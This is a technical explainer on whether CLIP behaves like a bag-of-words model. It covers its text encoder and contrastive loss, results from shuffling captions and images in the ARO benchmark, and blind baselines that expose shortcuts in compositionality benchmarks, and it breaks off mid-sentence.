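# Word order and sentence structure in CLIP: bag-of-words behaviour and shuffling tests

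## How CLIP matches images to captions and what "bag of words" means

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, after training it on 400 million images and the texts that accompanied them on the web (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). People use its score to search picture collections and to sort pictures into categories. The image generator Stable Diffusion uses the part of CLIP that processes text, and many chat models that accept pictures use the part that processes images (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026, *CLIP Is Shortsighted*).

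The captions "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same six words, but only the first is true of a photograph of a horse grazing. A model that gave both the same score would detect a horse, grass and eating, but not which one eats the other. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a large benchmark built partly from such pairs. On this example, BLIP, another image-text model, picked the wrong caption with 81% probability.

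The phrase "bag of words" comes from text processing, where it means a representation of a text that keeps the words and how often each occurs but drops their order. The expression goes back at least to a 1954 article by the linguist Zellig Harris. Applied to CLIP, it can mean several things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model scores the match between an image and a caption.

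### From caption to score

CLIP is a dual encoder. One network turns the image into a vector, another turns the text into a vector of the same size, and the model compares only these two final vectors, called embeddings.

The text network first splits the caption into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Hugging Face's *CLIP* page lists a vocabulary of 49,408 tokens for the released model ViT-B/32. Common words usually take one token, and rarer words are split into several. The tokenizer also adds a start marker and an end marker, so "the horse is eating the grass" becomes eight tokens.

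The network then looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token and adds a second vector, the position embedding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. CLIP learned these position vectors in training and has 77 of them, which limits the length of a caption. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the model longer and longer descriptions and found that retrieval improved only slowly beyond 20 tokens. They concluded that the later positions had received too little training, because most of CLIP's training texts were short. This has little effect on the usual word-order tests, which use captions from COCO and Flickr30k. Lavoie and colleagues found that these average 13.5 and 15.8 tokens, respectively.

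Next come 12 transformer layers. In each of them an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors. In CLIP's text network attention runs one way only, so that a token draws on itself and on what precedes it, never on what follows. The end marker is therefore the one token that can gather information from the whole caption, as *ReFACT* (2023), a work on editing CLIP's text encoder, points out, and CLIP takes its vector as the summary of the text. In the notation of *TuneVLSeg* (2024):

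$$W_{i} = \mathcal{L}_{i}(W_{i-1}), \qquad z = P^{\top} W_K^N$$

Here $W_0$ is the list of the $N$ token vectors with their positions added, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the $i$-th transformer layer, $K$ is the number of layers, $W_K^N$ is the last layer's output for the end marker, and $P$ is a learned matrix that projects this output into the space that text and images share. Before the projection, CLIP also rescales the end marker's vector with layer normalisation. Finally, the model divides $z$ by its length to get the text embedding $v = z / \lVert z \rVert$, which has length one.

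In ViT-B/32, the image network cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches and runs them through its own transformer to produce an image embedding $u$, also of length one. The score is the dot product $u \cdot v$. Because both vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between them and is called cosine similarity. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

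The two horse captions contain the same tokens in a different order. Counting the start marker as place 1, "horse" receives the vector for place 3 and "grass" the vector for place 7 in the true caption, and the reverse in the false one. If the network merely averaged its inputs, both captions would give the same result, because the word and position vectors have the same sum in either order. But attention computes its weights from word and position together, so "horse" in place 3 can affect the vector for "eating" differently from "horse" in place 7. Attention is also one-way, so "eating" has access to "horse" in the true caption and to "grass" in the false one.

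So nothing in CLIP's architecture forces it to ignore word order. The child-language model in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) learns from images and utterances with much the same training objective as CLIP, but its basic text encoder averages the word vectors and so cannot tell the two horse captions apart. The pseudocode that Radford and colleagues give for CLIP lists a similar encoder, a continuous bag-of-words model, as an alternative to the transformer. The released models all use the transformer, so if they ignore word order, they learned to do so in training.

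### The contrastive loss

Radford and colleagues trained the two networks together, from scratch, on batches of $N = 32{,}768$ matching image-text pairs. For each batch the model computes the score of every image with every text, about a billion scores, and training pushes the scores of the true pairs up relative to the rest. The quantity that training minimises is the contrastive loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

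In this formula, $u_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th image in the batch, $v_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, where $j$ runs over the whole batch. The model learns the temperature $\tau$, which is a positive number. The first fraction is the model's probability for the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions, and the second is its probability for the right image for caption $i$ among all $N$ images, which is why the loss is "two-way". The loss would be zero if all these probabilities were 1, and $\ln 32{,}768$, or about 10.4, if the model scored all pairs alike.

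The temperature $\tau$ matters for interpreting the word-order experiments because it can turn small differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability. Cosine similarities between CLIP's images and texts tend to lie close together, and dividing them by a small $\tau$ widens the gaps. Training starts at $\tau = 0.07$ and may lower it to 0.01. At 0.01, a caption whose cosine similarity is only 0.01 higher than a rival's gets 2.7 times the rival's probability.

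The wrong captions in a training batch belong to other images and almost never contain the same words as the right caption in a different order, so the loss does little to directly train CLIP to tell such captions apart.

### Cross-encoders

The main alternative to a dual encoder is a cross-encoder, a single network that processes the image and text together and outputs one matching score. When a cross-encoder processes the word "eating", it can use the part of the image that shows the horse's mouth. A dual encoder has to fit whatever matters about the caption into one vector without access to the image, and whatever matters about the image into another vector without access to the caption.

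Dual encoders are used despite this limitation because they are fast. A dual encoder can embed a million images once, store the vectors and answer each new query with dot products. A cross-encoder has to process every image-caption pair afresh, as Geigle, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2021) stress in *Retrieve Fast, Rerank Smart*. Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow*, measured search times on one graphics processor. For a single query, their cross-attention model took 4 seconds to search 1,000 images and 19 seconds to search 5,000. When a dual encoder first selected ten candidates and the slower model ranked only those, the search took 0.12 seconds in both cases.

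Current systems still divide the work this way. *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model of each type, both built on the same underlying network. The embedding model compares vectors by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. The reranker processes the query and candidate together and computes its score from the probability that its next word would be "yes" or "no". A cross-encoder like this has more opportunity to use word order than an embedding model, but it won't necessarily do so.

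### Recall@1, forced choice and chance

Most of the numbers in this field come from two kinds of test, one of which is retrieval. In retrieval, the model ranks a whole collection for each query, and Recall@1 is the share of queries for which the correct item comes first. If the right photograph ranks first for three of four captions, Recall@1 is 75%. Miech and colleagues trained two dual encoders on COCO, one with a true bag of words as its text encoder and the other with BERT, a pretrained transformer language model. On Flickr30k, Recall@1 was 27.2% with the bag of words and 24.4% with BERT. Both models were small by CLIP's standards, so the result is weak evidence about how good a text encoder can get, but it shows that a model can do respectable retrieval without access to word order.

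In a forced-choice test, the model scores the true caption and one or more false ones for the same image, and it succeeds if the true caption scores highest. If it succeeds on 60 of 100 photographs, each with a pair of captions like the horse and grass example, its accuracy is 60%.

Both figures are hard to interpret without the chance level, the average result of random scoring. Chance is 50% with two captions and 20% with five. For retrieval, it is 25% among four photographs and 0.02% among the 5,000 images of the standard COCO test. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2026) reports both measures for CLIP on CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple coloured shapes. CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time, and its Recall@1 over all the captions in the set was 36%. The 36%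 is the stronger result relative to chance, which was 1% for retrieval and 50% for the choice between two captions.

Accuracy can also fall well below chance. On the relation pairs in ARO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 25% for a model called FLAVA, where guessing would give 50%. A model that ignored word order could score that low only by accident, so FLAVA's scores evidently depended on word order and were mostly higher for the wrong order.

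### Three claims in one phrase

A text encoder $f$ is a bag of words in the strict sense if its output is the same for every ordering of the words:

$$f(w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n) = f(w_{\pi(1)}, w_{\pi(2)}, \ldots, w_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi$$

where $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ are the words of the caption and $\pi$ is any reshuffling of their places. An encoder that averages word vectors meets this definition exactly. CLIP does not, and when researchers call it a bag of words they mean one of three weaker things:

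(a) Shuffling a caption hardly changes its score.

(b) CLIP cannot use word order to choose the right caption for an image.

(c) CLIP's embeddings hold no information about how the words, or the things in the picture, relate to one another.

For a strict bag of words, reordering a caption's words does not change its score, every forced choice between rearrangements ends in a tie, and no analysis of the text embedding can recover the order. In a real model, some of these can be true while others are false.

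*When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) reports that CLIPScore, a measure of caption quality based on CLIP's cosine similarity, is almost the same for "A man is walking into the room" and "A room is walking into the man". Even with such a small gap, CLIP would win every forced choice if the true sentence always scored slightly higher, say 0.31 against 0.30. Conversely, shuffling the words could change scores a great deal but raise them as often as it lowered them, leaving accuracy at chance. Measuring how far the score moves therefore cannot replace testing whether CLIP finds the right caption.

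Failure at choosing captions also doesn't show that the embeddings lack the information needed to choose correctly. The two horse captions could get the same score because the text embedding or the image embedding does not record who eats whom, or because both record it in forms that the dot product fails to match up. Koishigarina and colleagues, who define "BoWness" as a general tendency to treat inputs as unordered sets of concepts, separate these possibilities by examining each embedding on its own. On synthetic pictures of coloured animals, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with swapped colours 50% of the time, exactly the rate expected by chance. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen embeddings, could name a given animal's colour with 100% accuracy from the text embedding and 95% from the image embedding. For colours in such simple scenes, then, claim (b)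 holds and claim (c) is false.

CLIP appears to do worse at representing the relation between two objects. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, trained a probe to tell captions like "cat on mat" from their reversals, "mat on cat". A strict bag of words scores exactly 50% on this test because both captions contain the same words. The probe on CLIP's text embedding scored 57.4%, and Garg and Shani caution that even this may partly reflect which caption is more plausible, since cups are on tables more often than tables are on cups.

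A result of 57 per cent falls between ignoring word order and understanding syntax, as do most results on real models. Researchers therefore measure how much the score or Recall@1 drops after shuffling, how far forced-choice accuracy rises above chance, and how much more a probe recovers from the embedding than from a plain word count. CLIP is not the only model that partly ignores word order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) cites the finding that shuffling the tokens degrades BERT much less than one would expect.

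A model can also be sensitive to word order without using it to work out grammatical relations, such as who is eating whom. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first two sentences of long image descriptions, retrieval got worse for all four models they tested, including CLIP, and by as much as 8.5% for Google's SigLIP 2. A strict bag-of-words model would have shown no change. But the swap left every sentence intact and the description still true, so the drop shows that the models depend on where words appear in the sequence.

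## Retrieval with shuffled captions

The idea of testing models on scrambled text comes from research on text-only language models. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, took test items that classifiers based on BERT and similar models had answered correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five of six two-way tasks from the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, 75% to 90% of the answers stayed the same. On the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of guessing. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, instead pretrained the language model RoBERTa on sentences with shuffled words, then fine-tuned it on normal text. It scored on average only 3.3 points lower than the same model pretrained on normal sentences. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context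 Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, shuffled a long passage of Wikipedia and measured how much less it helped a model predict the text that followed. Shuffling the words within each group of three made the passage 14% less useful for predicting the next 256 tokens, and shuffling all its words made it 41% less useful.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied the method to CLIP. They had found that CLIP and three similar models often failed to tell a caption from rearrangements of itself, and they wanted to know why the usual tests had not revealed this. Those tests mostly measure retrieval, so the researchers shuffled the words in each caption and measured retrieval again.

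### The test on COCO and Flickr30k

They used the standard test sets, with 5,000 images for COCO and 1,000 for Flickr30k, and five captions per image. In each run they applied one type of shuffle to every caption in the set, left the images alone and computed retrieval afresh. They ran each shuffle with three random seeds and averaged the results. Four of the shuffles, with the examples that Yuksekgonul and colleagues give, are:

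| Shuffle | Example |
|---|---|
| None (original caption) | remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair |
| Nouns and adjectives only | green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene |
| Everything else | remarkable scene behind a blue ball with a green chair |
| Order of the trigrams | a green chair remarkable scene with a blue ball behind |
| Words inside each trigram | scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair |

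Each shuffle disrupts a different part of the caption. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives keeps the sentence grammatical but changes which adjectives describe which nouns, so the ball becomes green and the chair remarkable. Shuffling all the other words keeps "blue ball" and "green chair" together and moves only the connecting words. Reordering whole trigrams (groups of three neighbouring words) keeps most neighbours together, while shuffling the words within each trigram roughly preserves the caption's left-to-right order. O'Connor and Andreas had used both trigram shuffles on language models.

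For retrieval, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a harsher condition that shuffles all the words. Their example turns "the grass is eating the horse" into "eating the grass horse the", which also drops the "is". Even a full shuffle keeps a little of the original order by chance. In a random arrangement of $n$ words, two neighbours stay next to each other in the same order with probability $1/n$, so on average $(n-1)/n$ pairs survive out of the original $n-1$. For a ten-word caption, that is 0.9 pairs out of nine.

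The milder shuffles sometimes leave a caption unchanged. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that when the forced-choice captions from the same work were rebuilt with the original shuffling code, 18% of the items had a "shuffled" caption identical to the true one. For example, the noun-and-adjective shuffle can't change a caption with only one noun and one adjective. The retrieval test uses the same four shuffles, so it probably understates their effect a little.

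Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured retrieval in both directions. Text Recall@1 is the share of images for which the top-ranked caption is one of the image's own five. Image Recall@1 is the share of captions for which the correct image ranks first. Text Recall@1 is usually higher because any of the five captions counts as correct. On COCO, chance is 0.02% in both directions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested CLIP (ViT-B/32) and FLAVA as released, but for BLIP and X-VLM, another image-text model, they used versions with extra training on COCO for the COCO test and on Flickr30k for the Flickr30k test.

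### How much recall the models lost

On COCO, text Recall@1 came out as follows, in per cent:

| Captions | CLIP | FLAVA | X-VLM | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3 | 45.4 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 33.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Everything else shuffled | 41.5 | 39.2 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Trigrams reordered | 41.1 | 38.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| Words shuffled within trigrams | 40.4 | 39.4 | 73.9 | 76.7 |
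| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 33.8 | 63.3 | 69.0 |

CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 50.3% of the 5,000 COCO images when the captions were intact and for 34.1% when all their words were shuffled, a relative loss of 32%. On Flickr30k, this text Recall@1 fell from 78.4% to 58.7%, a loss of 25%. Image Recall@1 fell by similar proportions, from 30.1% to 20.5% on COCO (32%) and from 59.1% to 42.3% on Flickr30k (28%). The standard deviation over the three seeds was at most 0.7 points, so chance differences between shuffles do not explain the losses.

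Among the other models, BLIP lost 15% of its text Recall@1 on COCO and 7% on Flickr30k, where it fell from 97.2% to 90.2%. X-VLM lost 20% and 10%, and FLAVA lost 26% and 29%.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses of most models as marginal. This fits some conditions, such as BLIP on Flickr30k, which lost between 2% and 2.5% of its text Recall@1 when the trigrams, the words inside them, or the words other than nouns and adjectives were shuffled. With the same three shuffles on COCO, BLIP lost about 6% and X-VLM 7% to 8%. CLIP's losses were not marginal, since it lost 17% to 20% of its text Recall@1 on COCO and 11% to 14% on Flickr30k even with the milder shuffles. Recall@5 is less strict, because it counts a success if a correct item is among the first five, but CLIP still lost 19% of it on COCO when all words were shuffled, compared with 6% for BLIP.

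A high starting recall also makes a loss look small. When the captions of 1,000 Flickr30k images were fully shuffled, BLIP's failures more than tripled, from 28 to 98, while CLIP's less than doubled, from 216 to 413. CLIP therefore depends more on word order than BLIP does if we measure the recall lost, but less if we measure the growth in failures. Both measures are valid, so comparing models with such different starting scores doesn't show which one uses word order more.

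The evidence that a model can do well at retrieval without word order is stronger than the evidence for the word "marginal". BLIP scored higher with every caption scrambled (69.0%) than CLIP did with every caption intact (50.3%). With scrambled captions, CLIP scored 34.1%, about 1,700 times chance.

### Which words the shuffle moves

Comparing the milder shuffles is more informative about CLIP than the size of any one loss. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives attaches colours to the wrong objects, so it should hurt a model that represents which attribute belongs to which object more than a shuffle that keeps "blue ball" together. On COCO, BLIP lost 10.4 points when only the nouns and adjectives were shuffled, 4.7 when everything else was shuffled, and 12.4 when all the words were shuffled. X-VLM showed much the same pattern.

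The two shuffles lower CLIP's retrieval performance by almost the same amount, 8.3 and 8.8 points, so the drop seems to depend little on whether the moved words carry the meaning of the scene. This would be expected if CLIP mostly reacts to the caption becoming odd, and it agrees with CLIP's weaker results on the forced-choice test with swapped attributes in the same work. But the conditions differ in how many words they move, and BLIP and X-VLM had extra training on these datasets, so the contrast between the models may have more than one cause.

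Captions left unchanged by the shuffle have little effect on the measured loss. In image retrieval, an unchanged caption gives the same result as before, so the effect is easy to bound. The noun-and-adjective shuffle lowered CLIP's image Recall@1 on COCO from 30.1% to 24.4%, or 5.7 points. If as many as 18% of the captions were unchanged, and they were of average difficulty, the loss among the rest would be $5.7 / 0.82 \approx 7.0$ points.

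### Shuffled images

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scrambled the images and left the captions intact. They cut each image into four horizontal strips, four vertical strips or a three-by-three grid of patches, and put the pieces back in random order, so an object that was below another could end up above it.

Shuffling an image's rows or columns lowered CLIP's scores about as much as the milder caption shuffles did. Its text Recall@1 on COCO fell from 50.3% to 40.2% with shuffled rows and to 41.0% with shuffled columns. Shuffling nine image patches did more harm than any caption shuffle, lowering text Recall@1 to 28.4%, a relative loss of 44%. Image Recall@1 fell less, from 30.1% to 20.9%. With nine patches, text Recall@1 on COCO fell from 81.4% to 59.4% for BLIP, from 79.1% to 46.3% for X-VLM, and from 45.4% to 18.2% for FLAVA, a relative loss of 60%. The effect of the nine patches could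 be called modest only on Flickr30k, where BLIP still reached 87.5% and X-VLM 85.5%.

These losses are harder to interpret than those from shuffled captions because they combine the effects of a wrong layout and broken objects. Shuffling a caption leaves every word whole, but dividing a photograph into a grid cuts through the horse as well as separating it from the grass. The cuts also pass through some of CLIP's own image patches, because a side of seven patches does not divide evenly into thirds. The amount of recall that models keep is less surprising given BagNet, an image classifier restricted to small local pieces of the picture. BagNet does well on ImageNet, and *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* cites it as a sign that a model can reach high accuracy by adding up local cues.

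### What the size of a drop can mean

CLIP gets most of the information it uses in these tests from the words, regardless of their order. With shuffled captions, it kept 68% of its text Recall@1 on COCO and 75% on Flickr30k, so a scrambled caption evidently still identifies one photograph among thousands quite often. A strict bag-of-words model would have kept 100%, so CLIP is not one, but the size of the drop has more than one possible explanation.

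A small drop may only mean that the test is easy. The competing captions in COCO and Flickr30k describe other photographs and rarely contain the same words, so a model seldom needs grammar to find the right match. If only one photograph shows a horse grazing, a model can match it to its caption even when the words are scrambled. CLIP's smaller drop on Flickr30k is consistent with this, since the model chooses among 1,000 images there rather than 5,000, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

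Pretraining on shuffled text hurts a language model more on some tests than on others. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) tested Sinha and colleagues' shuffled-text models on harder tasks. On two of these, the model pretrained on shuffled text was on average 1.75 points behind the normal one. On a group of tasks that depend more on context, the gap was 8.1 points. These tasks include sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where "he" could be either man and only the structure of the sentence settles which. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the shuffled-text models had kept some information about normal word order, partly because the shuffling moved whole words and so kept the tokenizer's pieces of each word in order. Shuffling whole words in a CLIP caption also keeps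 these pieces in order.

A model that uses grammar can also show only a small drop if it reconstructs the original word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes how to use a pretrained language model to search for the most likely order of a set of words. Random shuffling lowered the scores of language models on nearly all GLUE tasks, but the drop became small or disappeared when the researchers first restored a likely order with this method. In most sentences, then, the words largely determine their order. "Eating the grass horse the" has one sensible reading, and a person given this caption would pick the right photograph. Retrieval with such captions therefore cannot distinguish a model that ignores word order from one that reconstructs it.

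A large drop is no easier to interpret, because a shuffled caption differs from the training text as well as from the original. CLIP learned from captions written by people, and a model may handle a string like "scene with remarkable a ball blue" badly just because it has rarely met anything similar. O'Connor and Andreas designed their language-model experiment around this problem. For each way $f$ of altering a passage, they computed the share of its usable information that the alteration removes:

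$$\mathcal{A}(f) = \frac{\mathcal{L}_f - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$ is the prediction loss of a model trained with the passage intact, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{none}}$ is the loss of a model trained without it, and $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the loss of a model trained with the altered passage. The score is 0 if the alteration removes none of the information the model could have used and 1 if it removes all of it. Each model is tested on the same kind of text it was trained on, so unfamiliarity does not inflate the score.

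They then trained one model on normal text and altered the passage only at test time. Deletions such as removing every word except the nouns did far more damage in this setup. When models had trained on the altered text, that deletion removed only 20% of the usable information for the next 256 tokens. The trigram shuffles did fairly little damage in either setup.

The CLIP experiment shuffled captions only at test time, so its 32% combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input, and the data don't show how large each effect is. Training a second CLIP on shuffled captions and testing it on shuffled captions would separate them. The bag-of-words dual encoder of Miech and colleagues comes close to this, though on a much smaller scale than CLIP. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) includes a version of Long-CLIP, a CLIP extended to longer captions, trained on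 shuffled captions. It uses this model to test whether the structure of training captions makes models favour certain positions in a text, rather than how much retrieval depends on grammar.

### Video retrieval and newer models

Shuffling has a smaller effect on models that search video. In *ICSVR* (2023), a study of several video retrieval models, shuffling the captions of the MSR-VTT collection lowered Recall@1 by 6.3% on average, and reversing their word order lowered it by 9.1%. On the DiDeMo collection, the drops were 5.5% and 5%. These models all use pretrained language models as text encoders. Reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other, but it did not consistently lower recall more or less than shuffling did, so the results give no sign that the models benefit from keeping those words together.

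The four image-text models above date from 2021 and 2022. For more recent models, the nearest evidence comes from moving whole sentences within long captions, which leaves the grammar of each sentence intact. Besides swapping the first two sentences, as described earlier, Lavoie and colleagues took the first two sentences of descriptions from the DOCCI dataset and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The copies add no information and leave the original sentences unchanged, yet retrieval got worse for CLIP, OpenCLIP (a version trained on other data), and Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The drop was largest for the two SigLIP models, even with only one or two copies. Some of the harm from shuffling could therefore come from moving informative words later in the caption, where these models make less use of them.

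The effect varies with the dataset. On Urban1k, a set of street scenes with long descriptions, swapping the first two sentences raised the original CLIP's recall by 0.1% in image retrieval and lowered it by 1.3% in text retrieval. On DOCCI, swapping the first and fourth sentences of the full description lowered Long-CLIP's recall by 9.7%.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. Lavoie and colleagues fine-tuned a model, DeBias-CLIP, on altered captions. They removed the opening summary sentence, sampled the remaining sentences in random order, and added padding in front. The same exchange of sentences then lowered retrieval performance by 3.5%. This suggests that much of the original loss came from the kind of captions the model was trained on, as O'Connor and Andreas would predict, although the padding and the missing summary may have contributed as much as the random order. SigLIP and SigLIP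 2 still lost more than 6% after the same training.

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also uses scrambled COCO captions, but with models that were not trained on image-caption pairs the way CLIP was. It measures how well the internal representations of vision models map onto those of language models, and the reverse. Predicting the language models' representations from the image became harder when the captions were reduced to their nouns, and much harder when they kept all their words in scrambled order. Neither change made it harder to predict the vision models' representations from the caption. So scrambling changed how the language models represented a caption but did not remove the caption's information about the image.

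## Picking the true caption from shuffled versions

The retrieval experiments followed from a forced-choice test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in which a model had to pick an image's true caption over four shuffled versions. All five captions contain the same words, so the model can tell them apart only by word order.

### Scores on COCO Order and Flickr30k Order

The test comes in two sets, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, which are part of the ARO benchmark. The false captions come from the four partial shuffles used in the retrieval test. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The models scored as follows, in per cent:

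| Model | COCO Order | Flickr30k Order |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 46.0 | 59.5 |
| X-VLM | 36.2 | 47.3 |
| BLIP | 32.1 | 36.9 |
| FLAVA | 3.9 | 12.9 |

A strict bag-of-words model would give all five captions the same score and, with ties broken at random, choose correctly 20% of the time. CLIP scored more than twice that on COCO and almost three times that on Flickr30k, so it has some preference for the true order. The preference is weak, though, since for 54% of the COCO images at least one of the four shuffled captions scored at least as high as the true one. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made the task easier by pairing each true caption with just one of ARO's shuffled captions. CLIP then chose correctly 72% of the time and people 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

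BLIP's low score is surprising because it does well on other parts of ARO. When the false caption swaps two attributes, as in "the open cat and the crouched door", BLIP chose correctly 88% of the time and CLIP 62%. So a model can match attributes to objects well and still have little preference for well-ordered text. BLIP's and X-VLM's extra training on COCO and Flickr30k may have lowered their scores. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO in the ordinary way, its retrieval improved but its score on COCO Order fell from 46% to 36%.

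FLAVA's 3.9% is far below chance, as was its 25% on ARO's relation pairs, so here too it mostly favoured the wrong order.

Published scores on these tasks also depend on how researchers run them. For CLIP ViT-B/32, Hsieh and colleagues measured 37.1% on COCO Order and 47.2% on Flickr30k Order, while the original work reports 46.0% and 59.5%. For the larger ViT-L/14, they measured 36.1% on COCO Order, while *Whispers from the Neighbors* reports 46.4%. Ties might explain these gaps of about ten points, because some "shuffled" captions are identical to the true one. If that happens in 18% of the items, as in the rebuilt set, counting ties as successes instead of failures can raise the score by up to 18 points. Random shuffling cannot explain the gaps, because the original scores varied by less than one point between random seeds.

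Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 CLIP models, which scored between 13.4% and 44.9% on COCO Order. The best was RN50, the smallest of the OpenAI models. Six models trained on 2 or 5 billion pairs from the open LAION collection all scored between 23% and 27%, although the largest has about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. Four models from the DataComp project, trained on 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 13 billion pairs, scored 13.4%, 16.4%, 21.5% and 23.2% respectively, so even the one trained on the most data was barely above chance. Larger models and more data evidently do not by themselves produce a strong preference for the true order.

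### Rejecting a caption without the image

The main objection to the order tasks is that a model can pass them without using the photograph. For example, one false caption for a picture of a duck reads "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water", which anyone who knows English can reject as ungrammatical without seeing the picture.

To find out how far this goes, Hsieh and colleagues ran two blind baselines on ARO and on two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList. Vera is a model that estimates how plausible a statement is in the light of common sense. The grammar model is a small language model trained to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Each simply picked the caption to which it gave the higher score. The table compares them, in per cent, with the best of the 17 CLIP models on each task:

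| Task | Chance | Vera | Grammar model | Best CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, COCO Order | 20 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, Flickr30k Order | 20 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| CREPE, replaced words | 16.7 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swapped words | 16.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, added negation | 16.7 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
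| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

A blind model came first on nine of the ten tasks, and which one did so depended on how the false captions were made. Shuffling produces broken sentences, and on the order tasks the grammar model beat the best CLIP model by 24 to 29 points. Swapping two attributes leaves the sentence grammatical but often makes it absurd, and there Vera did much better than the grammar model. Hsieh and colleagues also found that the true caption usually scored higher than the false one on both plausibility and grammar. They concluded that these benchmarks fail to measure whether a model understands how a scene's parts fit together. Their own test set, SugarCrepe, contains no shuffled captions, because they judged a shuffled caption "very unlikely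 to be plausible and fluent".

Two years later Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks of this general type. For 12 of them they measured how much more likely the true captions are than the false ones according to LLaMA2-13B, a language model that processes only text:

$$\text{Lik-Diff} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\left[\log P(C_p^i) - \log P(C_n^i)\right]$$

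Here $B$ is the benchmark, $C_p^i$ and $C_n^i$ are the true and false captions of item $i$, and $P$ is the probability that the language model assigns to a text. If both kinds of caption came from the same source, the difference would be close to zero. ARO was among the six benchmarks where the difference was furthest from zero.

They then used the likelihoods to choose captions. One score divides the log-likelihood by the number of tokens to measure plausibility alone. The other omits this division, so it also favours short captions, because each added token lowers the total. Udandarao and colleagues also trained captioning models and gave them no image at test time. The best blind scorer beat CLIP ViT-B/32 by 1.4 points on VALSE, 7.6 on VL-CheckList, and 9.5 on SugarCrepe, a benchmark designed to remove such shortcuts.

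The three results are not equally strong. The blind scorer in each comparison is the best of six, and CLIP ViT-B/32 is a small model. On VALSE, five of the six blind scorers had a lower average than CLIP, which also did better on captions about whether something is present in the picture. But where VALSE's false caption reverses who does what to whom, LLaMA chose correctly 88.6% of the time without the image, while CLIP did so 68.6% of the time with it. On the order tasks, all five versions of a caption have the same words, so a blind scorer can't use length and has to rely on plausibility and grammar.

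Filtering out easy items removes only the regularities that the models used for filtering can detect. Hsieh and colleagues selected SugarCrepe's items so that Vera and the grammar model would score no better than chance. Udandarao and colleagues then tried two classifiers from the same family as that grammar model, and each averaged about 68%. The language model Flan-T5-XL averaged 79.5%.

### Language priors and models that write captions

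Language models do even better than the grammar model on the order tasks. They assign a probability to each word given the words before it, so a scrambled caption gets a very low probability. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, compared several such models with BLIP, which can score a caption in three ways. BLIP has a dual encoder, a cross-encoder and a decoder that writes captions. For the decoder, Lin and colleagues scored a caption $t$ of $m$ tokens for an image $i$ by the average probability of its tokens (the geometric mean):

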